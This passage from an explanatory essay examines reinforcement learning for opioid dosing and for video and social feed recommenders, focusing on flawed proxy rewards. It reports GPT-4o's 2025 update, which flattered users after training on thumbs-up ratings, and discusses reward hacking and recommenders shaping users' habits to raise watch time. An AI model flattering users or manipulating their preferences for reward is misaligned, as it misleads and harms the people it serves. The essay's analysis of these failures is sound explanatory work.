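The survey data also have problems. Only 20.5% of the 6,553 patients in Kennedy and colleagues' study answered. Recent smokers answered less often than people who had never smoked (13.6% against 21.6%), which affects the estimates because tobacco use is one of the main predictors of opioid consumption. Kennedy and colleagues reweighted the answers to allow for this, which changed the median estimates by 37% on average and the 75th percentiles by 5%. The reweighting moved the median closer to that of an earlier phone survey for five of the ten operations, and the 75th percentile closer for only two. This is a modest success at best, although the phone survey was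 also an imperfect standard, with a 60% response rate.

The estimates also vary over time. After a sternotomy, in which surgeons cut through the breastbone, the 75th percentile was 168 morphine milligram equivalents (a unit that puts different opioids on one scale) in April 2019, 113 in July 2019 and 223 in July 2020. These amounts equal roughly 22, 15 and 30 five-milligram oxycodone tablets. Some of the variation may reflect real changes in patients or care, but a threshold that closely followed each new batch of answers would risk responding to random variation.

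A hospital can also get part of the benefit without a learning system. In a small randomised trial of hand surgery that Aljohani and colleagues review, some patients watched a short slide presentation about pain and opioids and then decided on the prescription with their doctor. They received an average of 6.4 oxycodone tablets, compared with 10 for the other patients, and both groups took about the same small number. Tools like Beth Israel's might add the most benefit for patients with unusual needs. In *Who doesn't fit?*, Yu, Marwaha and Kennedy (2022) used machine learning to look for patients whose needs exceed the guidelines.

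### Learning morphine doses from old records

Intensive care staff record pain, pulse and drugs throughout the day, which produces much richer data than a text-message survey. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine* (2019), Lopez-Martinez, Eschenfeldt and colleagues described what they believed was the first RL system to recommend painkiller doses. They trained it on records of 6,843 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The system learned entirely offline, and no patient received a dose it chose.

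The program divides each stay into hours. Its state consists of the patient's pain score from 0 to 10, heart rate, breathing rate and any doses of 16 other painkillers. It has 14 possible actions: no morphine, ten steps of one milligram up to 10 mg, and three wider bands above that. The reward for each hour is the average of three parts, all of which run from about −1 to 1:

- Pain: 1 − 2p/10, where p is the pain score
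- Heart rate: close to 1 between 60 and 100 beats a minute, and close to −1 outside that range
- Breathing: close to 1 in the middle of the range from 12 to 20 breaths a minute, and close to −1 well outside it

For a patient with a pain score of 6, a pulse of 110 and 16 breaths a minute, the three parts of the reward are −0.2, −1 and 0.93, so the reward is about −0.09. If a dose lowers the pain score to 2, the pulse to 90 and the breathing rate to 14, the parts become 0.6, 1 and 0.76, and the reward rises to about 0.79.

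The formula gives poor scores at the extremes. Someone with no pain, a normal pulse and only four breaths a minute gets (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Someone in the worst possible pain, with a normal pulse and normal breathing, gets (−1 + 1 + 0.93)/3, or 0.31. The first score is slightly higher, even though four breaths a minute is an emergency and slowed breathing is one of morphine's most serious side effects. Rewards from later hours also count, which might steer a policy away from a dose that slows breathing this much, but the reward contains no separate penalty for death.

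YouTube's REINFORCE generator adjusts the probability of each action directly. The morphine program uses another method, *Q-learning*, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for giving dose a to a patient in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the patient's state an hour later, and the maximum is the value of whichever dose then looks best. The program recommends the dose with the highest Q. When the records are fixed, the weak point is the maximum. A dose that doctors seldom gave may have a value that is much too high by accident, the maximum will pick it out, and the error then spreads to the estimates for earlier hours. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues used a variant of the method that curbs such overestimates.

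Lopez-Martinez and colleagues couldn't measure how patients would have fared under the program, so they compared its recommendations with what doctors had done. Doctors gave morphine in 5.8% of the hours in the test records, and in 99% of those hours the program recommended morphine too. This measure ignores the hours when doctors gave no morphine, so a program that recommended it every hour would score 100%. The program did recommend more continuous dosing than the doctors gave. The researchers point to clinical studies in which continuous dosing relieved pain at least as well without more short-term side effects. They call the work an illustrative example and say that any use on patients would need extensive trials first.

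### Adding survival to the reward

A treatment may lower a patient's pain score but make them more likely to die later. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, examined this risk by training two policies that differed only in their rewards. They used 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the earlier database. The policies set hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative (propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine). A recurrent network summarises the patient's history, much as one summarises watch history at YouTube. Training also penalises a policy for departing from the doses that clinicians gave, to keep it from choosing combinations for which the records contain little data.

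Policy A is trained only to reduce pain. Policy B has the same pain penalty, plus a penalty ten times the maximum pain penalty if the patient dies during the stay or within 30 days of discharge. Policy B scores −0.4 for a patient who survives with pain averaging 40% of the maximum, and −10 for one who feels no pain but dies. Before discounting, lowering average pain by a tenth of the scale raises policy B's score as much as lowering the risk of death by one percentage point. Discounting gives later deaths less weight. With γ at 0.99 an hour, a penalty 100 hours away has about 37% of its full weight.

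Romero-Hernández and Camara then measured how closely clinicians' doses in the test records matched each policy. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. But deaths were more common with closer agreement with policy A (a rank correlation of 0.119) and less common with closer agreement with policy B (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with several serious illnesses, for whom policy A recommended more opioid and less propofol than policy B.

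Clinicians choose doses according to how ill someone is, so it's unclear from the records whether policy A kills patients or policy B saves them. If the sickest patients tend to get more opioids, their doses will most often match a policy that recommends more opioids, and they will die more often whatever the dose does. Romero-Hernández and Camara found that policy A did tend to reproduce the dosing typical of patients with more illnesses. They call their findings preliminary and describe them as associations, not effects. It is clearer that the design of the reward mattered, because the two policies learned from the same data by the same method but treated the frailest patients in opposite ways when only one policy's reward included a value for death.

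### PowerED, which learns while patients use it

PowerED does learn online from people with opioids, but it doesn't choose drugs. Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, describe a 12-week phone program for people who had gone to one of two emergency departments in Michigan with pain, and who reported some recent opioid misuse. Each week, PowerED chose one of three kinds of session for each person:

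- A recorded call of under five minutes with advice on pain and safe opioid use
- A longer recorded call of five to ten minutes
- A 20-minute live call with a counsellor

Automated calls up to five times a week asked about pain and opioid use. Three of the questions, about the past 24 hours, produced the score that PowerED tried to lower. They asked how often the person had needed more opioid than prescribed, had taken someone else's opioids, and had used opioids for other troubles such as anxiety or poor sleep. "Several times" counts as 1, "once or twice" as 2 and "not at all" as 3. The risk score is

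7 − [(need − 1) + (friend − 1) + (symptoms − 1)]

Someone who needed extra medication once or twice, never took anyone else's, and used opioids several times to sleep has answers of 2, 3 and 1. Their score is 7 − (1 + 2 + 0) = 4. Scores range from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Anyone who reports taking no opioids that week also scores 1.

The learning algorithm is LinUCB, the contextual bandit that Li and colleagues designed for Yahoo's front page. It gives each kind of session an optimistic score:

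θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of facts about the person and the week, such as pain, earlier misuse and how many sessions they have had. The weights θ, learned separately for each kind of session, turn those facts into a predicted benefit. A summarises the people who have already had that kind of session, so the second term is large when few of them resembled this person. α sets how much that uncertainty counts. The algorithm picks the kind of session with the highest score. If a live call and a recorded one had the same score, PowerED chose the recorded one to save the counsellors' time.

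PowerED made about 2,439 weekly decisions for 228 patients. It chose live calls 33.5% of the time in the first five weeks of the study and 16.4% after 125 weeks. Patients' risk scores improved as the study went on, even after Piette and colleagues adjusted for how far each patient had got through the program. The improvement was clearest among the 48 patients with the most misuse at the start. In this group, the estimated average score was 2.3 for patients in the program during its first week and lower, at 1.3, for those in it after 120 weeks.

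The early figure of 33.5% is about what random choice among three options would produce, and PowerED began by choosing at random. The later drop shows that its choices changed, but it is less clear what the program had learned. Recorded calls may work as well as counsellors for most people. But in 81% of the weeks with data, the person already had the best possible score, which left little room for one session to do better than another. If PowerED couldn't detect a difference, its design, which favoured saving counsellors' time, would also have pushed it towards recorded calls.

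The improvement in risk scores is even harder to interpret, because the analysis includes only people who received PowerED. Enrolment ran from November 2018 to May 2021, and the pandemic forced staff to switch from recruiting in person to recruiting by phone. People who joined late may have differed from those who joined early. A comparison group would show whether scores improved over the same months without a learning algorithm.

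The trial had a comparison group that received only pamphlets. Its registry entry, University of Michigan's *Reducing Non-Medical Opioid Use*, lists 459 participants, whom the researchers randomly assigned to PowerED or to pamphlets alone. The main outcome is a questionnaire score for opioid misuse one, three and six months after the emergency visit. Comparing the two groups' scores is the real test of whether PowerED helps, but Piette and colleagues' paper doesn't report that comparison.

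The best evidence that this kind of system can work comes from an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, which Piette and colleagues summarise. The researchers randomly assigned 278 people with chronic pain to standard phone therapy or to an RL program that chose a longer therapist call, a shorter one or a recorded session for each patient every week. Pain-related disability improved at least as much in the RL group as with standard therapy, within the trial's margin, and the program used less than half as much therapist time. However, the program learned to allocate counselling, which is much safer to experiment with than opioids.

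### What an online prescriber would need

None of the key studies in Aljohani and colleagues' September 2026 review involves an RL system that decides how much opioid to give surgical patients and learns from the results as it goes. Most of the AI systems in these studies predict or monitor pain. Doseformer predicted pain with 92% accuracy in a study of 999 heart and chest surgery patients. It also suggests doses to anaesthetists, but still needs a randomised trial. The largest study followed 14,747 patients who could give themselves painkillers by pressing a button on a pump, while an AI-based quality index helped staff manage the pumps. Moderate to severe pain affected 21.7% of these patients, compared with 26.3% of earlier patients treated without the index.

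Some tools already influence opioid doses in the operating theatre. In *Intraoperative use of the machine learning-derived nociception level monitor*, patients woke up in less pain when anaesthetists used a machine-learning monitor to guide doses of fentanyl, a strong opioid, than when they used blood pressure and heart rate. The monitor responds to the patient during the operation, which is control feedback, but it doesn't revise a dosing policy based on what happens to patients afterwards.

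An online prescribing algorithm would learn from patients as it treats them. Its actions might be the number and strength of tablets, the other painkillers to send home, and later whether to approve a refill. Its state could include the operation, previous opioid use and the amount taken in hospital. Some of the feedback is easy to collect. *Identifying Patient Characteristics Associated With Opioid Use to Inform Surgical Pain Management* used automated text messages to collect surgical patients' reports of their pain, how well they could manage it, and how many tablets they had taken, for up to 28 days.

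Persistent opioid use, the harm that matters most, takes longer to appear. If the hospital discharged 100 surgical patients a week and checked for persistent use after 90 days, the program would write nearly 1,300 prescriptions before the first result arrived. On YouTube, a 20-minute delay in feedback made Online Matching noticeably worse. A hospital would therefore be tempted to reward the program for a result available sooner, such as less pain in the first week, and that would favour larger prescriptions.

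Persistent use is also uncommon enough to make learning slow. Suppose 4% of patients became persistent users after a large prescription and 3% after a small one. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An algorithm that learned this separately for each operation and kind of patient would need many times more.

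Optimistic exploration rules such as LinUCB favour untried actions, but doctors usually have good reason to avoid an opioid dose that nobody has tried. A hospital could let the program vary prescriptions only within the range that doctors already consider reasonable, say between 8 and 12 tablets after a particular operation. This would be much safer, and it would resemble an ordinary randomised trial that shifts gradually towards the better option. The program would learn nothing about doses outside the range, but that is probably an acceptable limitation.

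Learning from old records first would spare patients some of the experiments, but it brings back the problem that Romero-Hernández and Camara faced. Suppose surgeons give large prescriptions mainly to people who they think will be in a lot of pain, and their impressions never reach the database. These invented figures show how many patients end up in severe pain:

| Surgeon's impression | Small prescription | Large prescription |
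|---|---|---|
| Expects little pain | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Expects a lot of pain | 50 of 100 (50%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| All patients | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) |

Within each row, the larger prescription works better. A program trained only on the totals would treat large prescriptions as a cause of pain and give small ones to the people who most need help. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. The program would need either a record of what the surgeons noticed or some prescriptions that didn't depend on what they noticed, such as those from a randomised trial.

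### Patients whose pain the records miss

Records also carry forward any unfairness in past care. If two groups of patients each need 20 tablets after the same operation, but doctors give the first group 20 and the second group 10, everyone may take all the tablets they are given. A model trained on those records to predict consumption will then predict half as many tablets for the second group. Its predictions will be accurate, but doctors who follow them will keep leaving those patients in pain.

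A program that learned from pain scores could do better, because the scores would show that the second group was still in pain. It would need accurate scores from those patients, and enough cases in which some of them had received a larger dose. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues note that pain scales don't work at all for some people, such as children who cannot speak. Romero-Hernández and Camara's training includes a safeguard that keeps a policy close to what clinicians did, which would also tend to preserve any inequality in how they treated patients.

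In Kennedy and colleagues' data from Beth Israel, 22.6% of White patients answered the survey, compared with 12.4% of Black patients and 11.8% of Hispanic patients. That comes to roughly 1,080 White respondents and 90 Black respondents. Even if all 90 had had one of the ten most common operations, that would average only about nine per operation. Reweighting can make those nine count for more, but it can't show how much answers would have varied among hundreds of Black patients. The survey also left out people who didn't speak English or had no valid mobile number.

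In the same data, patients who went home without opioids count as having taken none. They made up more than half of the 2,868 people for whom the researchers had a consumption figure. The zero is accurate for patients who needed no opioids, but if a doctor underestimated a patient's pain, the database records the doctor's decision as the patient's need.

PowerED has a similar problem, since there are relatively few of the patients it most needs data on. Black participants made up 24% of the whole group but 38% (18 people) of those with the most misuse at the start. Piette and colleagues warn that limited diversity in the training data can lead to biased decisions, and call for larger studies in more varied populations. When a system learns online, the first patients from a small group are also at greater risk of poor decisions, because the program chooses for them while it still has little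 data on people like them.

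## When the measured reward is not what is good for the person

YouTube's recommender is rewarded based on viewing time or predicted satisfaction, and PowerED is rewarded based on answers to a short phone questionnaire. Both rewards are proxies for what the people involved care about, such as whether the evening was worth it or whether they got better. But *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a program can't use a broad aim such as keeping users entertained to choose the next post, whereas it can use a prediction of what the user will click.

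An RL system works only on the proxy, even if the proxy and the good it stands for may agree most of the time. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a policy can be the best possible for the task as engineers specified it and still miss the task's purpose. They link the choice of reward to the risk of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

### Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap

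Suppose the time people spend watching a video depends on its worth to them and its pull, meaning how hard it is to stop watching. The two vary independently from video to video, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one minute. If an app picks the most-watched of ten random videos, people will on average watch it for about 2.2 minutes longer than a typical video, with worth and pull each adding 1.1 minutes. If the app picks the most-watched of a million, they will on average watch it for about 6.9 minutes longer, with 3.4 from each.

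If pull is harmless, viewers do better under the larger search, although the gap between the extra minutes and their value triples. But suppose each minute of pull takes away two minutes' worth of value, perhaps through lost sleep. Compared with a typical video, the best of ten then leaves viewers 1.1 minutes' worth worse off and the best of a million leaves them 3.4 worse off, while the app records a threefold improvement.

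Clicks were an imperfect measure of what was good for YouTube's viewers. In a 2021 account of its recommender, YouTube describes a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon footage and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. When the company added watch time to its signals in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was imperfect too, because people also stay up late watching random videos that they later regret.

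Measuring the reward over a longer period can close part of the gap between it and what is good for the person. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In one Facebook experiment, a random group of users got a feed with fewer of the company's quality measures, such as those against clickbait. After a month they were more active than other users, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had overtaken that of a comparison group.

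YouTube's REINFORCE generator counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, far too short to capture either effect. A longer horizon would not necessarily solve the problem, because people can return for years to an app they wish they used less. It would also give the system more to gain from changing its users.

### People who watch what they don't value

A company might optimise the wrong thing even if it wanted only to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

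In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video, the impulsive side continues to the next one with probability p, which they call the content's *moreishness*. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all, and they treat its preferences as the person's real ones.

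While the reflective side is interested, each video is worth v to it. Its interest survives each video with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) videos. The time each video takes would be worth W if the person spent it on something else. Once the reflective side has had enough, the impulsive side continues for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, which are worth nothing and cost W each. This gives:

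- Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five videos on average. The platform changes only the moreishness:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. If the platform raised moreishness step by step, sessions would lengthen until the user suddenly quit. This may help explain why some of the heaviest social media users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

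The platform could not detect the problem from session length alone, because a user with p at 0 and q at 0.9 also watches ten videos on average but gets a net benefit of 10.

Moreish content isn't always bad, because a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose the value of each video rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + p. The net benefit then peaks at about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and sessions average 6.2 videos. Users benefit from longer sessions up to that point, but as p rises further, the benefit falls while sessions keep growing, and it is zero again at a p of about 0.90, when sessions reach 14.5 videos.

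The model makes some debatable assumptions. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the measure of what is good for the user, although people who plan to watch lectures may be happy that they watched comedy instead. It also assumes that users can foresee a bad session and stay away. If habit or a notification gets them to open the app anyway, they can end up worse off than if they had never used it.

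There is good evidence, though, that what people do is a poor guide to what they want. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, but 35% left it on when it was on by default, so neither figure measures how many people wanted it.

People in the industry object that companies don't simply maximise engagement. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that executives care most about long-run retention (usually measured by the number of daily users) and would give up a lot of engagement for it. Practitioners writing in Lawfare also say that a platform has to be healthy and enjoyable to last. These are fair points, and a company that tracked retention would notice users quitting. But in the example above, people still open the app when p is 0.8, even though they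 get only a fifth of the possible benefit. Retention is a low standard because it shows only that people prefer the app to no app.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether what Twitter users engaged with in February 2023 differed from what they said they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets mainly by predicting engagement, such as replies and retweets, so the study is about the choice of proxy and not about RL in particular.

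The 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, participants preferred the algorithm's choices, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (by 0.17). Readers felt happier (by 0.12) but also angrier (by 0.27). Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms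 for whether users come back.

Overall, users only slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but the algorithm got them to look at many more tweets. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than those with the algorithmic feed.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore also a proxy for what is good for them, and it may favour a feed that agrees with their politics. However, the re-ranking used only a small set of tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked, and the participants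 were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A newer study found a similar mismatch after Twitter became X. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement), the values in posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30, while the values the algorithm promoted among those posts scored −0.15.

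Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible for the mismatch, because X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people often reply to posts they disagree with. The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

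A feed can apparently reduce exposure to toxic content without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports that this happened in a two-month experiment, in which one of the feeds gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often. All three studies concern social media feeds, and replies probably matter much less to a recommender that earns its reward from viewing time. The studies make it plausible that YouTube has a similar gap, but they can't show how big it is.

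### Do satisfaction surveys solve the problem?

Platforms can reply that they already ask people what they value. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewings get no rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings viewers would have given. It checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were using surveys about individual items.

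The surveys seem to do some good. In a 15-day test at Facebook, ranking political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms also told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

The predictions can be weak, however, partly because so few people answer the surveys. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If answers followed a bell curve, using such a model to choose the best of ten random videos would improve the average answer by about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for a perfect model. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), most existing methods still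 rely on behaviour as a proxy for satisfaction, on strong assumptions about causes or on old data. A model that infers satisfaction mainly from viewing habits may repeat the mistake the surveys were meant to correct.

The answers are also an imperfect measure of what is good for the viewer. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but a four or five on a five-point scale. If YouTube's viewers are equally generous, most viewing will pass its four-star threshold and count as valued. A rating for one video also doesn't show whether the viewer wanted to watch six of them. Someone could give every episode five stars and still regret staying up until two in the morning.

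Asking people about their overall experience should reveal that regret, but ranking changes rarely affect the answers much. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 users found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

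These results may mean that ranking has little effect on most people's lives. There could also be larger effects on a vulnerable minority, or effects that reach everyone by changing what creators make, which the results don't show. Either way, an RL system can learn almost nothing from a reward that barely changes with its actions. Designers are therefore likely to keep using ratings of single videos, which are more sensitive to ranking even though they capture less of what matters.

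It is also unclear how much weight YouTube gives to satisfaction. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers on balancing engagement with satisfaction. The paper is evidence of a trade-off, but it doesn't show how YouTube handles that trade-off today. YouTube's engineers have since trained the Learned Ranking Function on a long-term measure of satisfaction. YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone, however. It notes that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and it uses human reviewers' judgements to limit how often it recommends such videos.

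### A chatbot that learned to please

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows how user approval can fail as a reward. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered the chatbot. Users found that the updated model flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The following week, OpenAI said publicly that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but results on the company's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

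A thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read an answer, but the effects of bad advice may take months to appear. Training on other users' ratings had already taught the model to flatter people, so it didn't need to learn from each person in real time to do so.

### Four possible rewards for an opioid program

Designers of an opioid program would face the same choice among imperfect proxies. Four obvious candidates are low pain scores, high patient satisfaction, few refill requests and no tablets taken. These invented figures show what might happen after one kind of operation:

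| Tablets prescribed | Average pain (0–10) | Satisfaction (0–10) | Ask for more tablets | Take no opioids | Persistent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 6.0 | 25% | 75% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 10% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 5% | 37% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1% | 35% | 4.0% |

Ten tablets provide most of the pain relief with little extra risk of persistent use, yet none of the four rewards would lead a program to choose ten. Other figures would lead to different choices, but each reward has a predictable bias.

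A program rewarded only for lowering pain scores would prescribe 40 tablets. It would prescribe any amount of extra opioid for the slightest improvement in pain, because the reward includes no penalty for side effects or later dependence.

*Satisfaction* favours 20 tablets in this example, assuming that nausea and constipation make 40 less popular. It reflects more of the patient's experience than a pain score does, and it could teach a program to explain treatment well if explanations were among its actions. But if the program could only choose drugs, it would learn to give people what they asked for. A patient who was becoming dependent might be most satisfied with another prescription, much as ChatGPT's users gave a thumbs-up to flattery.

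A reward for *few refill requests* also leads to 40 tablets, since people with plenty of tablets don't need to ask for more. If the reward were instead for few refills granted, and the program also decided on refills, it could score even higher by refusing them all. Patients who gave up or got tablets from a relative would then count as successes.

A program rewarded when patients take no tablets would prescribe none. The quarter of patients who came back for more would lower its score, but it would still score far better than if it prescribed any. It would get the same reward for a patient who lay awake in severe pain without tablets as for one who felt fine.

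A designer could combine rewards, for example by adding the average pain score to the percentage of persistent users multiplied by a weight, c, and having the program minimise the total. With the figures above, the program would choose ten tablets for any c between 0.25 and 8. It would choose a larger prescription if c were lower, and no tablets if c were higher. To set c, someone would have to decide how much pain in the first week is worth one extra case of persistent use per hundred patients, which is an ethical judgement that more data can't settle.

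PowerED's reward is closest to the last of the four. PowerED gets no reward for reducing pain. Anyone who reports taking no opioids gets the best score, 1, however much pain they are in, and so does anyone who takes opioids but reports none of the three kinds of misuse. Someone in severe pain who takes an extra tablet once or twice a day scores 2, which is worse than the score for someone with the same pain who takes nothing.

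The score also relies on what patients say over the phone, and they might under-report misuse out of embarrassment or to please the program's counsellors. Piette and colleagues removed one reason to lie by asking people who reported no opioid use other questions, so that denying use didn't shorten the call. PowerED's flaws are unlikely to do much harm because it can't withhold medication. The worst it could easily do is favour the kind of session that made patients least willing to admit to misuse, but the same reward would be dangerous in a program that controlled prescriptions.

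### The drug company's alert

American doctors have already used prescribing software with a badly wrong objective. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, studied an alert in Practice Fusion's electronic health records. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, agreed to pay Practice Fusion about $1 million to add the alert, in order to sell more of Purdue's long-acting opioids, which release the drug slowly. The alert didn't use RL or learn from anyone, but doctors had no reason to doubt that it was impartial medical guidance.

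The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. It prompted the doctor to record a pain score. If a patient scored four or more twice within four months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain after a longer questionnaire, the software displayed a menu of treatments. The menu included opioid therapy regardless of the patient's condition, although the drugs' labels warned against using long-acting opioids for milder or short-lived pain. The alert used a genuine clinical measurement, the pain score, to make a sales message look like medical advice.

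Li and Zhou compared 5,401 doctors who used Practice Fusion with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. They analysed claims under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, from 2013 to 2021. While the alert was running, the affected doctors had 5.9% more annual claims for long-acting opioids, relative to the comparison group. That is about 0.8 extra claims per doctor each year. In 2019–2021, after the company removed the alert, the difference was 11.6%. (The later period includes a few months in early 2019 when the alert was still active.)

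Doctors everywhere were prescribing fewer long-acting opioids as regulators tightened the rules, so these percentages reflect a smaller decline among the affected doctors, not an increase. Between 2013–2015 and 2019–2021, their average annual claims fell by 41%, from 16.2 to 9.5, while the comparison group's fell by half, from 17.5 to 8.7.

There is strong evidence that the alert caused the difference, although the study wasn't a randomised trial. The doctors had adopted the software before Purdue's deal, and the two groups' prescribing had followed similar trends until then. Prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which the alert didn't promote, showed no significant difference.

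Li and Zhou conclude that the alert had a lasting effect because it changed doctors' habits, not because addicted patients kept returning for more. The affected doctors were prescribing to more patients rather than giving more to each one, and the effect was about as large among doctors who had moved to a new location or employer. Li and Zhou estimate that these habits accounted for about 54% of the alert's effect even while it was running.

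The changed habits would also affect any program later trained on these doctors' records, because offline learning would treat the extra prescriptions as ordinary clinical judgement. Unless the records showed which software each doctor had used, the program's designers could not easily find the prescriptions that the alert had influenced.

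## When changing the person raises the reward

Purdue paid for Practice Fusion's alert because it expected doctors to prescribe more. An RL system could change people's habits without anyone planning it, if people with the new habits earned it more reward. The argument has four premises:

- The system counts rewards that arrive later.
- Its actions change the person.
- Some of those changes lead to more reward.
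- The system's data show which actions led to the extra reward.

If all four are true, training will tend to favour actions that cause the profitable changes. This is *preference shaping*, which means changing what a person wants or does through the sequence of actions taken towards them. The system doesn't need an intention, or even a concept of a person, to do this. YouTube's REINFORCE generator, for example, reinforces a recommendation more strongly when more viewing follows it, whether the viewer has learned something, sunk into a low mood or picked up a habit.

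### How a longer horizon can favour bait

Suppose a video app can show two kinds of video. Useful videos hold a viewer for 10 minutes in every session. Bait holds them for only 8 minutes in the first session, but that session gets them hooked, and afterwards bait holds them for 14. With a discount of γ per session, the two choices are worth:

- Useful videos: 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10 / (1 − γ)
- Bait: 8 + 14γ + 14γ² + … = 8 + 14γ / (1 − γ)

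An app that counts only the present session (γ = 0) shows a new viewer useful videos, which bring 10 minutes of viewing, rather than bait, which brings 8. With γ at 0.9, useful videos are worth 100 and bait is worth 134, so the app shows bait, giving up two minutes today for four extra minutes in every later session. The two are worth the same, 15, at γ = 1/3, and above that the app chooses bait.

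The same numbers could apply to chess lessons, which a beginner watches for 8 minutes and someone who knows the rules watches for 14. Teaching people chess would then raise the app's reward in the same way, because any change in a person that lengthens sessions raises it, whether or not the change is welcome.

A long horizon can also protect viewers. Suppose useful videos never drive anyone away, but half of the hooked viewers quit for good after each session. Bait is then worth 8 + 0.9 × 14 / (1 − 0.45), or about 31, far below the 100 for useful videos. Bait is worth less than useful videos whenever more than about 4% of hooked viewers quit after each session. With γ at 0.99, that threshold falls to about 0.4%. An app with a long horizon would therefore avoid bait that made people quit but serve bait that produced a lasting habit.

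This protection works only if the app counts the people who leave. Suppose 100 viewers get hooked and half of them quit. The 50 who stay watch a total of 700 minutes per session, while 100 viewers of useful videos would watch 1,000. But each remaining viewer averages 14 minutes instead of 10, so a team that tracks only that average will record an improvement.

### How far the premises hold

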